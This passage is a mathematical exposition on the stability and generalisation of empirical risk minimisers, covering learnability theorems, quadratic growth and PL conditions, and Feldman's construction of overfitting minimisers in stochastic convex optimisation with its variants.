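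The weaker notion averages over the choice of the example to replace. A rule A is stable at level ε if

(1/n) · Σᵢ |f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − f(A(S), z)| ≤ ε

for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test example z. Uniform stability requires each of the n terms to be small, whereas here a few can be large. A majority vote over the whole sample still fails the test, because in a near-tie about half of the examples can reverse the result. A vote among only the first √n examples passes with ε = 1/√n, since replacing any of the others has no effect.

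The theorem is that a problem is learnable exactly when some rule is stable in this sense, at a level that tends to zero, and asymptotically minimises the empirical risk. Asymptotic minimisation means that the rule's expected optimisation error tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution.

Such a rule learns because the exchange argument uses only the average over i. Its expected excess risk is at most its stability level plus its expected optimisation error.

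For the converse, suppose that some rule A learns. Let A′ run A on the first √n examples and discard the rest. Then A′ still learns, though more slowly. It is stable at level 2B/√n, because at most √n of the n terms in the average are nonzero and none exceeds 2B. Its generalisation gap is small, because it does not use most of the training sample. It remains to show that A′ nearly minimises F_S, since some other point might have a far lower training loss.

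The proof treats the training sample itself as a distribution that gives each of its n examples the same probability. The population risk under this distribution is the empirical risk F_S. A learns under every distribution, including this one, so if k is large enough, A returns a point with close to minimal empirical risk when given k random draws from the sample.

If k is also much smaller than √n, the draws probably contain no repeats and so behave like an ordinary sample from D. The same output then has close to the lowest possible population risk. Most of the training sample was not used to compute this output, so its empirical and population risks nearly agree. The minimum of F_S must therefore be close to the lowest population risk. The population risk of A′ is also close to that value, and so is its training loss, because its gap is small.

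This step implies that, in a learnable problem, the minimum training loss is a good estimate of the lowest achievable risk, even when the point that attains it has a high risk. For convex losses on the unit ball with L = 1, regularised minimisation gives an explicit bound. The minimum of F_S is at least F_S(ŵ_λ) − λ/2, and the mean of F_S(ŵ_λ) is at least F(w*) − 2/(λn). With λ = 2/√n, the mean of the minimum training loss lies between F(w*) − 2/√n and F(w*), so an ERM that overfits badly does not have an unusually low training loss.

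Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues strengthen the theorem to uniform stability when the loss is convex or the rule may randomise. Their construction runs A on every subset of √n examples and returns one of the outputs at random. Each example belongs to only about 1/√n of the subsets, so replacing it changes the expected loss by at most about 2B/√n. In convex problems, the learner can return the average of the outputs instead.

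The theorem shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that every rule with a small optimisation error is suitable. A sharper test for exact minimisers is to delete a training example and measure how much the loss on that example changes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that an ERM learns under every distribution exactly when the expected size of this change, averaged over the training examples, tends to zero under every distribution at a common rate. An ERM that fails this test therefore has a high excess risk under some distribution. The linear example passes because deleting one training example matters only when the sample is close to a tie.

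The equivalence can fail for an individual distribution. Suppose the hypotheses are the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, and the loss is 0 if z belongs to the chosen subset and 1 otherwise. If z has a continuous distribution, every hypothesis has population risk 1, so every rule has zero excess risk. An ERM that returns the training sample has training loss 0, so its generalisation gap is 1, and deleting an example changes the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

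### Curvature around a set of minimisers

Strong convexity forces F_S to have a single minimiser. In *Algorithmic Stability I* (November 2026), Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen replace it with a condition that allows many. Let M_S be the set of all minimisers of F_S. Quadratic growth with constant λ means that

F_S(w) − min F_S ≥ (λ/2) · dist(w, M_S)²

for every w in W and every sample S, where dist is the distance to the nearest point of the set. The training loss may be flat along M_S but has to rise at a quadratic rate away from it. For example, let W be the square in which both coordinates of w lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be (w₁ − z)²/4. The minimisers form a line segment on which w₁ is the sample mean, and quadratic growth holds with λ = 1/2. An ERM can choose w₂ as erratically as it likes without affecting the loss.

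The condition limits how far the whole set can move. Suppose that S and S′ differ in one example, let u be a minimiser of F_S, and let r be its distance from M_S′. The function F_S′ − F_S is 2L/n-Lipschitz, and no point has a lower value of F_S than u. Moving from u to the nearest minimiser of F_S′ therefore lowers F_S′ by at most 2Lr/n. Quadratic growth requires this decrease to be at least (λ/2)r², so

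r ≤ 4L/(λn), and F_S′(u) − min F_S′ ≤ 8L²/(λn²).

The distance bound is twice the one for strong convexity. That calculation could add a second inequality because both functions had unique minimisers.

The chosen minimiser can still jump along the set, but its loss cannot change much. Let u and v be two minimisers of the same F_S, and let g(z) = f(u, z) − f(v, z). Since u and v have the same empirical risk, the average of the g(zᵢ) is zero. Replacing a training example zᵢ with z leaves both empirical risks within 8L²/(λn²) of the new minimum, and they now differ by (g(z) − g(zᵢ))/n. So g(z) is within 8L²/(λn) of every g(zᵢ). Because the g(zᵢ) average to zero, the losses of u and v differ by at most 8L²/(λn) at every test example.

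Adding the movement of the set itself gives γ ≤ 12L²/(λn) for every ERM, whichever minimiser it returns. The expected excess risk has the same bound.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a high-probability version that covers all the minimisers at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every minimiser of F_S has excess risk of at most

1310 · L² ln(e²/δ)/(λn).

Their proof treats the minimum training loss as a function of the sample. Replacing one example changes this minimum by an amount that depends only slightly on any other example, since replacing that example too alters the amount by at most 16L²/(λn²). A concentration theorem for sums of weakly dependent terms then gives the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ.

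For strongly convex losses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a bound proportional to 1/δ and suspected that this could be improved to a logarithm. The new bound depends on log(1/δ) and avoids the factor of log n in Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's result, but its constant is large. With L = 1, λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 13,000/n, compared with 24/n for the expected excess risk.

The high-probability result also covers approximate minimisers. An optimisation error of Δ adds L√(2Δ/λ) to the bound, so Δ must be of order 1/n² to keep the 1/n rate. A projected subgradient method with suitably weighted averaging reaches this accuracy in about n² steps.

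The same constant λ has to hold for every sample, which forces it to be small in the linear example. When the sample splits 51 to 50, the training loss rises with slope 1/101 away from its minimiser, over an interval of length 2. So λ can be at most 1/n, and the bound on γ becomes 12, which is useless for a loss between −1 and 1.

### Conditions on the gradient

A related condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, requires the gradient to be large wherever the training loss is well above its minimum:

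F_S(w) − min F_S ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖²/(2μ),

where μ is now a positive constant. When W is the whole space and the losses are non-negative and β-smooth, with bounded gradients at w*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use this inequality to bound the excess risk of every minimiser at once. For n ≥ 4β/μ, the main term is of order βv ln(1/δ)/(μ²n), where v is the variance of the loss gradient at w*. The remaining term falls like 1/n².

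These bounds do not require the chosen minimiser to be stable, and one of the paper's examples shows how unstable it can be. The parameters are a point x in the plane and an angle θ, and each example z is 0 or 1. The loss is half the squared distance between x and z · (cos θ, sin θ). Every angle θ gives a minimiser of F_S with x = z̄ · (cos θ, sin θ), where z̄ is the sample mean. An ERM may therefore pick θ = 0 when the first training example is 0 and θ = π when it is 1. If the sample is all zeros, changing its first example to 1 then changes the gradient at the test example z = 1 by 2 − 1/n.

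The loss at these minimisers is (z̄ − z)²/2 whatever the angle, so replacing one training example changes it by at most 1/n. If z = 1 with probability ρ, the expected excess risk is ρ(1 − ρ)/(2n), so the unstable minimiser still learns well. This counterexample contradicts a lemma of Zhu and colleagues (2025), which bounded the change in the gradient by a quantity of order 1/n.

A second example, in which the losses are convex, does produce overfitting. Here w consists of a number u between 0 and 1 and numbers v₁, …, v₂ₙ between −1 and 1. Each z is a random index from 1 to 2n, and the loss is

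f(w, z) = 1 − u + (1 − v_z)²/4.

The best choice sets u and every v_j to 1 and has zero loss. An ERM can set u = 1 and v_j = 1 for each index in the sample, but v_j = −1 for all the others, and still have zero training loss. Its loss on a fresh example is 1 whenever the index is not in the sample. Since n examples cover at most half of the 2n indices, its excess risk is at least 1/2 on every sample.

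The PL inequality holds here with μ = 1/4 for every n, but only because the term 1 − u always contributes a slope of −1. At the boundary u = 1, the constraint prevents u from increasing further to reduce the loss, and the slope gives no information about the coordinates v_j. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use this example to disprove a second claim by Zhu and colleagues, that the PL inequality guarantees that the excess risk of every ERM on such a constrained set vanishes.

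The problem shows up in the quadratic growth constant. If an index j occurs once in the sample, changing v_j from 1 to −1 raises the training loss by only 1/n but moves w a distance of 2 from the nearest minimiser. The constant is therefore at most 1/(2n), which is too small for a useful bound. The example does not settle what happens on the unit ball, because the diameter of its set W grows like √n.

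## Feldman's construction of a minimiser that overfits

An ERM can also overfit on the unit ball. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gave the first example, the guessing problem described earlier, in which each training example shows a random selection of the coordinates of an unknown point x.

Their question came from online learning, where the losses arrive one at a time and the learner chooses a new point after each one. Zinkevich had shown in 2003 that, for convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set in any dimension, the learner can keep its average loss within order 1/√n of that of the best fixed point. If the losses are independent random draws, the average of the learner's points has low excess risk. They asked whether ERM would also succeed under these conditions.

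### A coordinate that no example shows

Suppose that x = 0. An example then amounts to a random set of coordinates that are switched on, each with probability 1/2 and independently of the others. Let αⱼ be 1 if coordinate j is on and 0 if it is off. The loss is the length of the part of w that lies on the switched-on coordinates:

f(w, α) = √(α₁w₁² + … + α_d w_d²).

The origin has zero loss on every example, so the lowest population risk is zero. Let eⱼ be the point whose coordinate j is 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. If coordinate j is off in all n training examples, eⱼ has an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of 1/2.

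A given coordinate is off in the whole sample with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If d = 2ⁿ, the expected number of such coordinates is one, and the probability that there is at least one is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) > 1 − 1/e > 0.63.

An ERM that looks for such a coordinate and returns eⱼ therefore has excess risk 1/2 on most samples. For n = 20, the argument needs 2²⁰ dimensions, slightly more than a million, so with a million parameters it shows only that 19 examples are too few.

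Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a version with infinitely many coordinates, in which an empirical risk minimiser can overfit at every sample size under a single distribution. However large n is, with probability 1 some coordinate is off in every example in the sample.

In these examples the origin is also a minimiser, and an ERM that returns it does perfectly well. To remove this escape, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to every loss:

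0.01 · Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)².

The new loss is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, so the empirical risk has a single minimiser ŵ. Suppose coordinate j is off at every point in the sample. Then only the added term depends on wⱼ, and that term is smallest at wⱼ = 1. If ŵ were strictly inside the ball, it would minimise F_S over the whole space, so its coordinate j would be 1. Its length would then be at least 1, which is impossible inside the ball. So ŵ has length exactly 1.

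Every point of length 1 has a population risk of at least 1/2. The length of its switched-on part is at most 1, so it is at least the square of that length. The square has mean 1/2 because each coordinate is on half the time. Therefore F(ŵ) ≥ 1/2, while the origin has a population risk of at most 0.01.

However, the added term separates the training losses of the two points by only a tiny amount. Burla and Livni note that a point whose training loss is exponentially close to the minimum can still generalise in this construction. With n = 10 and infinitely many coordinates, each of the first 100 coordinates is on at least once in about 90% of samples. In those samples, the coordinates that are always off have weights of 2⁻¹⁰¹ or less in the added term, and moving along any other coordinate increases the training loss overall. The training loss at the origin is therefore within 10⁻³² of the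 minimum. An algorithm that stops slightly short of the exact minimum could return the origin and learn well.

### Replacing coordinates with nearly orthogonal vectors

The older example needs so many dimensions because it uses one coordinate axis for each possible mistake, and d-dimensional space has only d axes. Feldman instead uses directions that are at least 60 degrees apart, rather than perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with d.

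Let U be a finite set of vectors of length 1 such that ⟨u, v⟩ ≤ 1/2 for any two different members u and v. An example is a subset V of U, and its loss is

f(w, V) = max{1/2, max over v in V of ⟨v, w⟩}.

The distribution makes every subset of U equally likely. Equivalently, a separate fair coin toss for each vector decides whether V contains it.

The loss f(w, V) is 1/2 wherever w has an inner product of at most 1/2 with every vector in V. Elsewhere it is the largest of these inner products, and it reaches 1 at each vector in V. The loss is therefore the maximum of several linear functions, one of which is the constant 1/2, so it is convex. At any point between a and b, one of these functions, ℓ, attains the maximum. Its value there lies on the chord from ℓ(a) to ℓ(b), which is never above the chord from f(a, V) to f(b, V) because ℓ never exceeds the loss.

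The loss is also 1-Lipschitz. If ℓ attains the maximum at a, then

f(a, V) − f(b, V) ≤ ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) ≤ ‖a − b‖,

because the vectors in U have length 1 and the constant 1/2 does not change at all. Exchanging a and b gives the same bound in the other direction.

Now suppose that the learner returns a vector v from U. If V contains v, the loss is ⟨v, v⟩ = 1. If V does not contain v, every inner product in the maximum is at most 1/2, so the loss is 1/2. These two cases are equally likely for a fresh example, and therefore

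F(v) = (1/2) · 1 + (1/2) · (1/2) = 3/4.

The origin attains the lowest possible population risk, 1/2, so v has excess risk 1/4. Now suppose that v is unseen, meaning that none of the n sets in the sample contains it. Then its loss is 1/2 on every training example, so F_S(v) = 1/2. No point can have a lower empirical risk, so v is an exact minimiser.

When d = 2, six vectors fit in the plane, at angles of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Suppose the first training example contains the vectors at 0, 60 and 180 degrees, and the second contains those at 60, 240 and 300 degrees. The vector at 120 degrees is then unseen. Its inner product with its neighbours at 60 and 180 degrees is 1/2, and with the others it is negative. Its loss is therefore 1/2 on both training examples, although its population risk is 3/4.

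With two examples, each of the six vectors is unseen with probability 1/4, so the chance that at least one is unseen is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%. With ten examples the chance drops to 0.6%. Keeping it high as the number of examples grows requires more vectors, and therefore more dimensions.

The constant 1/2 in the loss allows the vectors to overlap. Without it, an unseen vector could have a positive loss on a training example through its inner product with a neighbour in V. The origin would have zero loss, so the unseen vector might no longer be a minimiser. With the constant, inner products of up to 1/2 do not affect the loss, which rises above 1/2 only when w is well aligned with a vector in V.

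### How many vectors fit

Feldman builds U from sign vectors, which have d entries, each 1 or −1. Two sign vectors have an inner product of at most d/2 exactly when they differ in at least a quarter of their entries. Dividing each vector by its length, √d, changes the bound from d/2 to 1/2.

To see how many such vectors exist, fix one sign vector and draw another at random. Their inner product is a sum of d independent fair tosses with values ±1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds d/2 with probability at most

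exp(−(d/2)²/(2d)) = e^(−d/8).

So each vector we add to U rules out at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of all sign vectors, including itself. We can keep adding vectors until we have ruled out every sign vector, which takes at least e^(d/8) steps. Feldman uses the simpler bound 2^(d/6), which is smaller than e^(d/8).

For d = 60, at most 60 vectors can be mutually perpendicular, but at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vectors can be 60 degrees or more apart from each other. For d = 600, at least 2¹⁰⁰ vectors can be that far apart.

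Later papers use other versions of U. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* draws vectors with entries 0 and 1 at random, and a union bound over all pairs shows that some draw of e^(d/258) vectors has the required separation. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) requires inner products between −1/8 and 1/8 and obtains 2^(d/178) vectors, so d must be about 178n instead of 6n. The number of vectors is still exponential in d, so the dimension remains proportional to the number of examples.

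### The theorem and its proof

Feldman proved that for n ≤ d/6, under the distribution above, there is an ERM whose excess risk is at least 1/4 with probability greater than 1/2. This ERM goes through U in a fixed order and returns the first vector that is in none of the training examples, or the origin if there is no such vector. It depends on U, which is part of the definition of the loss, but not on the distribution.

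It remains to show that an unseen vector probably exists. A given vector is missing from one example with probability 1/2, and from all n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The coin tosses for different vectors are independent, so the probability that every vector appears somewhere in the sample is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^|U| ≤ exp(−2⁻ⁿ · |U|),

where |U| is the number of vectors in U. The inequality uses 1 − t ≤ e^(−t). Since |U| is at least 2^(d/6), and n is at most d/6, the product 2⁻ⁿ · |U| is at least 1. The probability is therefore at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With probability of at least 0.63, some vector is unseen and the ERM returns it, which completes the proof.

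When d = 60, n = 10 and U contains 1,024 vectors, each vector is unseen with probability 1/1,024. On average one vector is unseen, and at least one is unseen with probability 0.63. This probability is 0.86 for n = 9 and 0.03 for n = 15.

When every vector in U appears in the sample, every ERM has zero excess risk under this distribution. A point has empirical risk 1/2 only if its loss is 1/2 on every training example, which means that its inner product with every vector in the sample is at most 1/2. If the sample contains all of U, the same point has loss 1/2 on every possible example. The failure therefore disappears quickly once n exceeds the base-2 logarithm of |U|.

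That logarithm cannot be much larger than d. Vectors of length 1 with inner products of at most 1/2 are at least 1 apart, so balls of radius 1/2 around them do not overlap. The balls all fit inside a ball of radius 3/2, so comparing volumes gives |U| ≤ 3^d. With n = 1.6d + 10 examples, the expected number of unseen vectors is therefore below 1/1,000 for any choice of U. A better set could improve the constant 1/6 in the theorem, but this construction cannot make ERM fail with far more than d examples.

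Feldman's construction needs exponentially fewer dimensions than the older example. For n = 20, it needs 120 dimensions, while the older one needs about a million. With a million parameters, Feldman's construction shows that 166,666 examples can be too few for an ERM, while the older example shows this only for 19. With 166,666 examples, regularised minimisation has an expected excess risk of at most 0.005 under every distribution with 1-Lipschitz convex losses on the unit ball.

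For d = 60, the covering argument guarantees excess risk of at most 1/4 with probability 1/2 once n reaches about 27,000, whereas the theorem shows that 10 examples are not enough. Both the upper and lower bounds grow in proportion to d. For a smaller target ε, Feldman makes each vector less likely to be in V and obtains a lower bound of order d/ε.

Uniform convergence needs at least as many examples as an arbitrary ERM, so it also requires a number that grows linearly with d. In the worst case, therefore, convexity does not reduce the number of examples that ERM or uniform convergence needs, which Feldman calls "somewhat counterintuitive".

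### How natural the losses are

A conference reviewer of Feldman's paper questioned its relevance to machine learning. The reviewer wrote that, in practice, a loss comes from applying a standard loss function to a single labelled training example. The reviewer did not see how such an example could produce the maxima in Feldman's construction, and asked for clear cases. After Feldman replied, the reviewer raised the paper's score for potential impact.

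The objection is right about losses that depend on w only through a single linear prediction, as in logistic regression. With bounded x and the usual Lipschitz condition, uniform convergence holds for these losses in any dimension, so none of them can reproduce Feldman's example. The theorem shows that convexity and the Lipschitz condition alone do not justify trusting an arbitrary minimiser, so any justification has to use a more specific property of the loss.

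The losses also take many bits to describe. Specifying V takes one bit for each vector in U, which is 1,024 bits for d = 60 but at least 2¹⁰⁰ bits for d = 600. The failure does not depend on this size, because Feldman gives another version, based on error-correcting codes, with at most d/2 different losses, each computable in time proportional to d.

### The instability of the bad minimiser

Suppose that Feldman's ERM returns an unseen vector v on a sample S. Replace any one training example with the set {v}, which contains only v. The loss of v on this example is 1, so its new empirical risk is

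F_S′(v) = 1/2 + 1/(2n).

The minimum is still 1/2, because the origin attains it. The vector v is no longer a minimiser, so the ERM has to return a different point.

Now take {v} as the test example. Its loss was 1 before the replacement. Afterwards {v} is in the training sample, and every minimiser of F_S′ has loss 1/2 on every training example, so the loss falls by 1/2. The points that this ERM returns always have a loss between 1/2 and 1, so γ is exactly 1/2. It stays at 1/2 however large n is, because the definition of γ includes even the most improbable samples, such as one made up entirely of empty sets.

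The replacement raises the training loss of v by only 1/(2n), but the ERM moves a distance of at least 1, either to another vector in U or to the origin.

The quadratic growth constant λ from the previous section is correspondingly small. After the replacement, every minimiser has an inner product of at most 1/2 with v, and the nearest one to v is v/2, at a distance of 1/2. Quadratic growth would require

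1/(2n) ≥ (λ/2) · (1/2)²,

so λ is at most 4/n. The stability bound for quadratic growth, 12/(λn) when L = 1, is then at least 3, which is useless for losses between 1/2 and 1.

The linear example also had a large γ, but its expected gap was small because, with 101 fair coin tosses, only about 4% of fresh replacements moved the minimiser. In Feldman's example, whenever the ERM returns an unseen vector v, half of all fresh examples contain v, and swapping any of these into the sample moves the minimiser.

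We can compute the expected gap exactly from the exchange argument. Let V′ be the fresh example. After V′ has replaced a training example, the ERM's loss on V′ is always 1/2. Before the replacement, the loss on V′ was 1 if the ERM had returned an unseen vector that V′ contains, and 1/2 otherwise. The average change is therefore 1/2 times 1/2 times the probability that an unseen vector exists:

expected gap = (1/4) · P(some vector is unseen).

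For d = 60 and n = 10, this is 0.158. For every n up to d/6, it is greater than 1/8.

The expected gap of a γ-uniformly stable algorithm is at most γ, so a gap of this size would rule out any γ below 1/8 even if we had not calculated γ directly. It also rules out the weaker stability that averages over the n possible replacements. In the linear example, the average change shrinks as n grows, although γ does not, whereas in Feldman's example it stays above 1/8 as long as n is at most d/6.

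### The minimisers that generalise

By the theorem, some ERM fails, but Feldman's construction also has ERMs that never do. The origin has loss 1/2 on every possible example. It minimises F and every F_S, and its generalisation gap is zero. The same holds for every point within 1/2 of the origin, since its inner product with any unit vector is at most 1/2.

An ERM that breaks ties in favour of the shortest vector therefore has no excess risk here. Regularised minimisation also returns the origin, which minimises both the training loss and the penalty. The bad ERM and these good ones have the same training loss on every sample, so we can't use training loss to choose between them.

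The bad minimisers are also rare in terms of volume. Burla and Livni discuss a thought experiment in which a learner picks a random solution among those that fit the data. In Feldman's example, this learner would almost certainly succeed in high dimensions. To see why, draw w uniformly from the unit ball and consider one vector v in U. The points with ⟨v, w⟩ > 1/2 all lie in a ball of radius √(3/4) around v/2, since

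‖w − v/2‖² = ‖w‖² − ⟨v, w⟩ + 1/4 < 3/4.

They therefore make up at most a fraction (3/4)^(d/2) of the unit ball. For d = 600 and 2¹⁰⁰ vectors, these fractions add up to less than one in ten million. Every other point of the ball has loss 1/2 on every example, so it is a minimiser with no excess risk. To overfit, Feldman's ERM has to select one of the rare minimisers that do have excess risk.

Gradient descent started at the origin would not find the exception either. Schliserman and colleagues observe that the loss is flat in a ball around that point. The gradient there is zero, so the algorithm never moves.

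Even so, no guarantee covering all minimisers can hold with d/6 examples or fewer. The theorem leaves open whether the failure depends on an unlucky choice of minimiser or can occur whichever minimiser is chosen.

### Feldman's two questions

In a remark in the full version of his paper, Feldman asks whether the same lower bound holds when the minimiser is unique. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had made their minimiser unique by adding a small term to their losses, but Feldman writes that for his own construction it is "unclear to us how to ensure uniqueness".

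The older method relies on the coordinates being separate. Its added term pulls every coordinate towards 1, and the loss on the sample opposes this pull only in the coordinates that appear in the sample, so the others can move towards 1. In Feldman's construction, exponentially many vectors share the same d coordinates. A small linear term that pulled w equally towards every vector in U would pull it towards their sum, which is the same whatever the sample, so the term could not single out an unseen vector.

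Feldman would also like a distribution for which the overfitting minimiser is unique and its training loss is lower, "at least by 1/poly(d)", than that of any point that generalises well. This margin may shrink as d grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/d.

The size of the margin matters because practical algorithms minimise the training loss only approximately. With a suitable step size, gradient descent is guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum after about 1/ε² steps. If the margin were 1/d², about d⁴ steps would guarantee a point that overfits, or roughly 13 million steps for d = 60. With the margin of 10⁻³² in the older example, the same guarantee would take about 10⁶⁴ steps. A distribution of the kind Feldman describes would therefore show that overfitting solutions not only exist but can be easy to reach. Burla and Livni constructed one in 2026, which answered both questions.

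## Which extra assumptions rescue an arbitrary minimiser

The losses in Feldman's construction have kinks and take an enormous number of bits to describe. Feldman therefore checked whether ERM still fails when the losses have to be smooth or quick to compute, when the learner adds a commonly used penalty, and when another norm replaces the Euclidean one. ERM fails in every case, and each proof needs only a modest change to the construction. However, an arbitrary minimiser is safe when the loss depends on w only through one linear prediction.

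### Smooth losses

The original loss has a kink wherever the maximum passes from one linear function to another. Feldman replaces the maximum with a sum of squared ramps. Let ν(a) be a² for positive a and 0 otherwise. For a subset V of the vectors in U, the new loss is

h(w, V) = Σ ν(⟨v, w⟩ − 7/8), summed over v in V.

Each ramp is zero until ⟨v, w⟩ exceeds 7/8, and then rises quadratically. At most one ramp is nonzero at any point of the unit ball. If the ramps for two vectors u and v were both nonzero at w, then ⟨u, w⟩ + ⟨v, w⟩ would exceed 1.75. But this sum is at most ‖u + v‖, which is at most √3, or about 1.73, because ⟨u, v⟩ ≤ 1/2. The slope of the loss is therefore at most that of a single ramp, which is at most 2 · (1/8) = 1/4.

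At v, the loss is (1/8)² = 1/64 if V contains v and 0 otherwise, so F(v) = 1/128. The origin has zero loss on every example. An unseen vector has zero training loss, and one exists with the same probability as before. So for n ≤ d/6, some ERM has excess risk 1/128 with probability greater than 1/2.

Feldman describes these losses as 1-smooth, but the second derivative of a² is 2, so they are 2-smooth. Halving them makes them 1-smooth and reduces the excess risk to 1/256. Multiplying them by 4 instead makes them 8-smooth and 1-Lipschitz, with an excess risk of 1/32. These excess risks are smaller than the original 1/4, but the number of examples that ERM needs still grows in proportion to d. Smoothness can make gradient descent more stable, but it does not remove the bad minimisers.

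### The ℓ₁ penalty

Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss guarantees learning, but adding the other common penalty, λ‖w‖₁, does not. Where all the coordinates of w are non-negative, ‖w‖₁ is their sum, which is linear, so a convex loss can include the opposite linear term and cancel the penalty there.

Let g(w, V) be the original loss with the maximum, and let c be the vector whose coordinates all equal 1/√d. Feldman's idea is to move the construction so that its centre is c, enlarge the ball to radius 2, and use the loss

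g(w − c, V) − λ(w₁ + … + w_d), with λ ≤ 1/√d.

The coordinates of each v in U are 1/√d or −1/√d, so those of v + c are 2/√d or 0. At such a point the penalty and the linear term cancel. Where some coordinates are negative, the penalty is larger than the linear term. The penalised training loss is therefore never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 at v + c if v is unseen. The penalised population risk is 3/4 at v + c and 1/2 at c.

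The learner is interested in the risk without the penalty, and the linear term could change the comparison. We can prevent this by putting c itself in U, so that every other v has ⟨v, c⟩ ≤ 1/2. Comparing v + c with the point 3c/2 then gives an unpenalised excess risk of at least

1/4 + λ√d · (1/2 − ⟨v, c⟩) ≥ 1/4.

Feldman's own version uses the squared ramps and gives 1/128. But several ramps can be nonzero at once on the larger ball, which undermines the proof's Lipschitz bound. The version with the maximum avoids this problem, and its losses are 2-Lipschitz.

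A convex loss cannot cancel the squared norm in this way. It would have to include the term −(λ/2)‖w‖², and it could stay convex only if the rest of it were already λ-strongly convex. The penalised training loss is therefore strongly convex for any convex losses. The ℓ₁ norm, by contrast, has kinks where a coordinate changes sign but is linear between them.

### Losses that are cheap to compute

Feldman obtains simpler losses by taking the vectors from an error-correcting code, which turns a message of k bits into a codeword of d bits. A decoder can recover the message even if the codeword contains r errors. If we write the bits as 1 and −1 and divide by √d, each codeword becomes a vector of length 1.

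Each position j in the message has one loss, f(w, j), and D is the uniform distribution over j from 1 to k. The loss is the larger of 1 − r/(2d) and the greatest inner product of w with any codeword whose message has a 1 in position j. Different codewords are far enough apart that a codeword has loss 1 if its own message has a 1 in position j, and otherwise has the minimum loss, 1 − r/(2d).

Suppose k = 6 and the training examples are positions 2, 5 and 2. The bad ERM forms a message with −1 in positions 2 and 5 and 1 everywhere else, and returns its codeword. This point has the minimum loss on every training example, but loss 1 on four of the six positions. In general, k/2 examples leave at least half of the positions unseen, so the excess risk is at least r/(4d). Codes exist with k = d/2 and r proportional to d, which keeps the excess risk above a constant for n up to d/4. The bad ERM overfits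 on every such sample, whereas in the original construction it overfits only when some vector is unseen.

The decoder makes it possible to compute the loss without searching through exponentially many codewords. If ⟨v, w⟩ exceeds 1 − r/(2d), then ‖v − w‖² is below r/d. Every coordinate in which the signs of v and w differ adds at least 1/d to this squared distance, so the signs differ in fewer than r coordinates. Decoding the signs of w therefore finds the only codeword that can affect the loss. With suitable codes, the computation takes time proportional to d.

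### Other norms

The same sign vectors work for every ℓ_p norm, (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p), with p from 1 to infinity. Feldman rescales the vectors to fit in the unit ball of that norm and rescales the inner products to make the losses 1-Lipschitz with respect to it. The rest of the proof is the same, and some ERM again has excess risk 1/4 for n ≤ d/6.

The norm changes how ERM compares with the best method. For p = 1, other methods need about (log d)/ε² examples, so an arbitrary ERM is still much worse. For p = ∞, every method needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case, and uniform convergence needs only slightly more.

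### Bounded losses without a slope limit

Every loss so far has had a bounded slope. If we require only that the loss takes values between 0 and 1, ERM can fail in the plane at any sample size.

The construction starts with m points spaced evenly around the edge of the unit disc. At each point v, a straight line at distance 1 − 2/m² from the centre cuts off a thin cap. Each subset V of the points defines a loss. On the cap of each v in V, the loss rises linearly from 0 at the cut to 1 at v, and it is zero on the rest of the disc. Its graph looks like a flat plate with parts of its rim bent upwards. Each cap extends through an angle of about 2/m on either side of its point, and neighbouring points are about 6.3/m apart, so the caps do not overlap and the loss never exceeds 1.

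Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether V contains each point. An unseen point then has zero training loss but a population risk of 1/2. If n ≤ log₂ m, then with probability at least 0.63 some point is unseen. Since m can be as large as we like, no finite number of examples is enough for every ERM and every distribution.

Adding vectors to this construction requires thinner caps, which make the losses steeper, rather than the extra dimensions needed in the earlier one. With m vectors the slope is m²/2, so making ERM fail with 20 examples takes about a million vectors and a slope of about 5 × 10¹¹. If the slope is bounded by a fixed L, the covering argument does show that a finite number of examples is enough, and this number grows with log L.

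Other methods can learn without such a limit. Feldman cites an online algorithm by Rakhlin and Sridharan that needs about 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, on a Euclidean ball of any dimension.

### One linear prediction per example

In a generalised linear model, each example consists of a vector x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and a label y, and the loss is

f(w, (x, y)) = ℓ(⟨w, x⟩, y),

where ℓ is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction ⟨w, x⟩. Logistic regression and support vector machines have this form. In 2008, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, gave short proofs of uniform convergence for such losses. Their general theorem uses convex duality, but a direct calculation is enough for the Euclidean ball.

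Give each training example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) a random sign σᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider the largest value over w of

(1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(w, zᵢ).

This measures how well the losses can be made to match random noise. By a standard symmetrisation argument, the expected maximum of F(w) − F_S(w) over the ball is at most twice the expected value of this quantity. Because ℓ is 1-Lipschitz, replacing the losses with the predictions ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ cannot reduce that expected value. The sum is then linear in w, and its maximum over the unit ball is

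‖(1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖.

The random signs make the vectors largely cancel. The products of different terms have mean zero, so the mean squared length of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ n. Therefore

E[max over w of F(w) − F_S(w)] ≤ 2/√n.

Every ERM on the unit ball thus has an expected excess risk of at most 2/√n in any dimension, the same bound as regularised minimisation.

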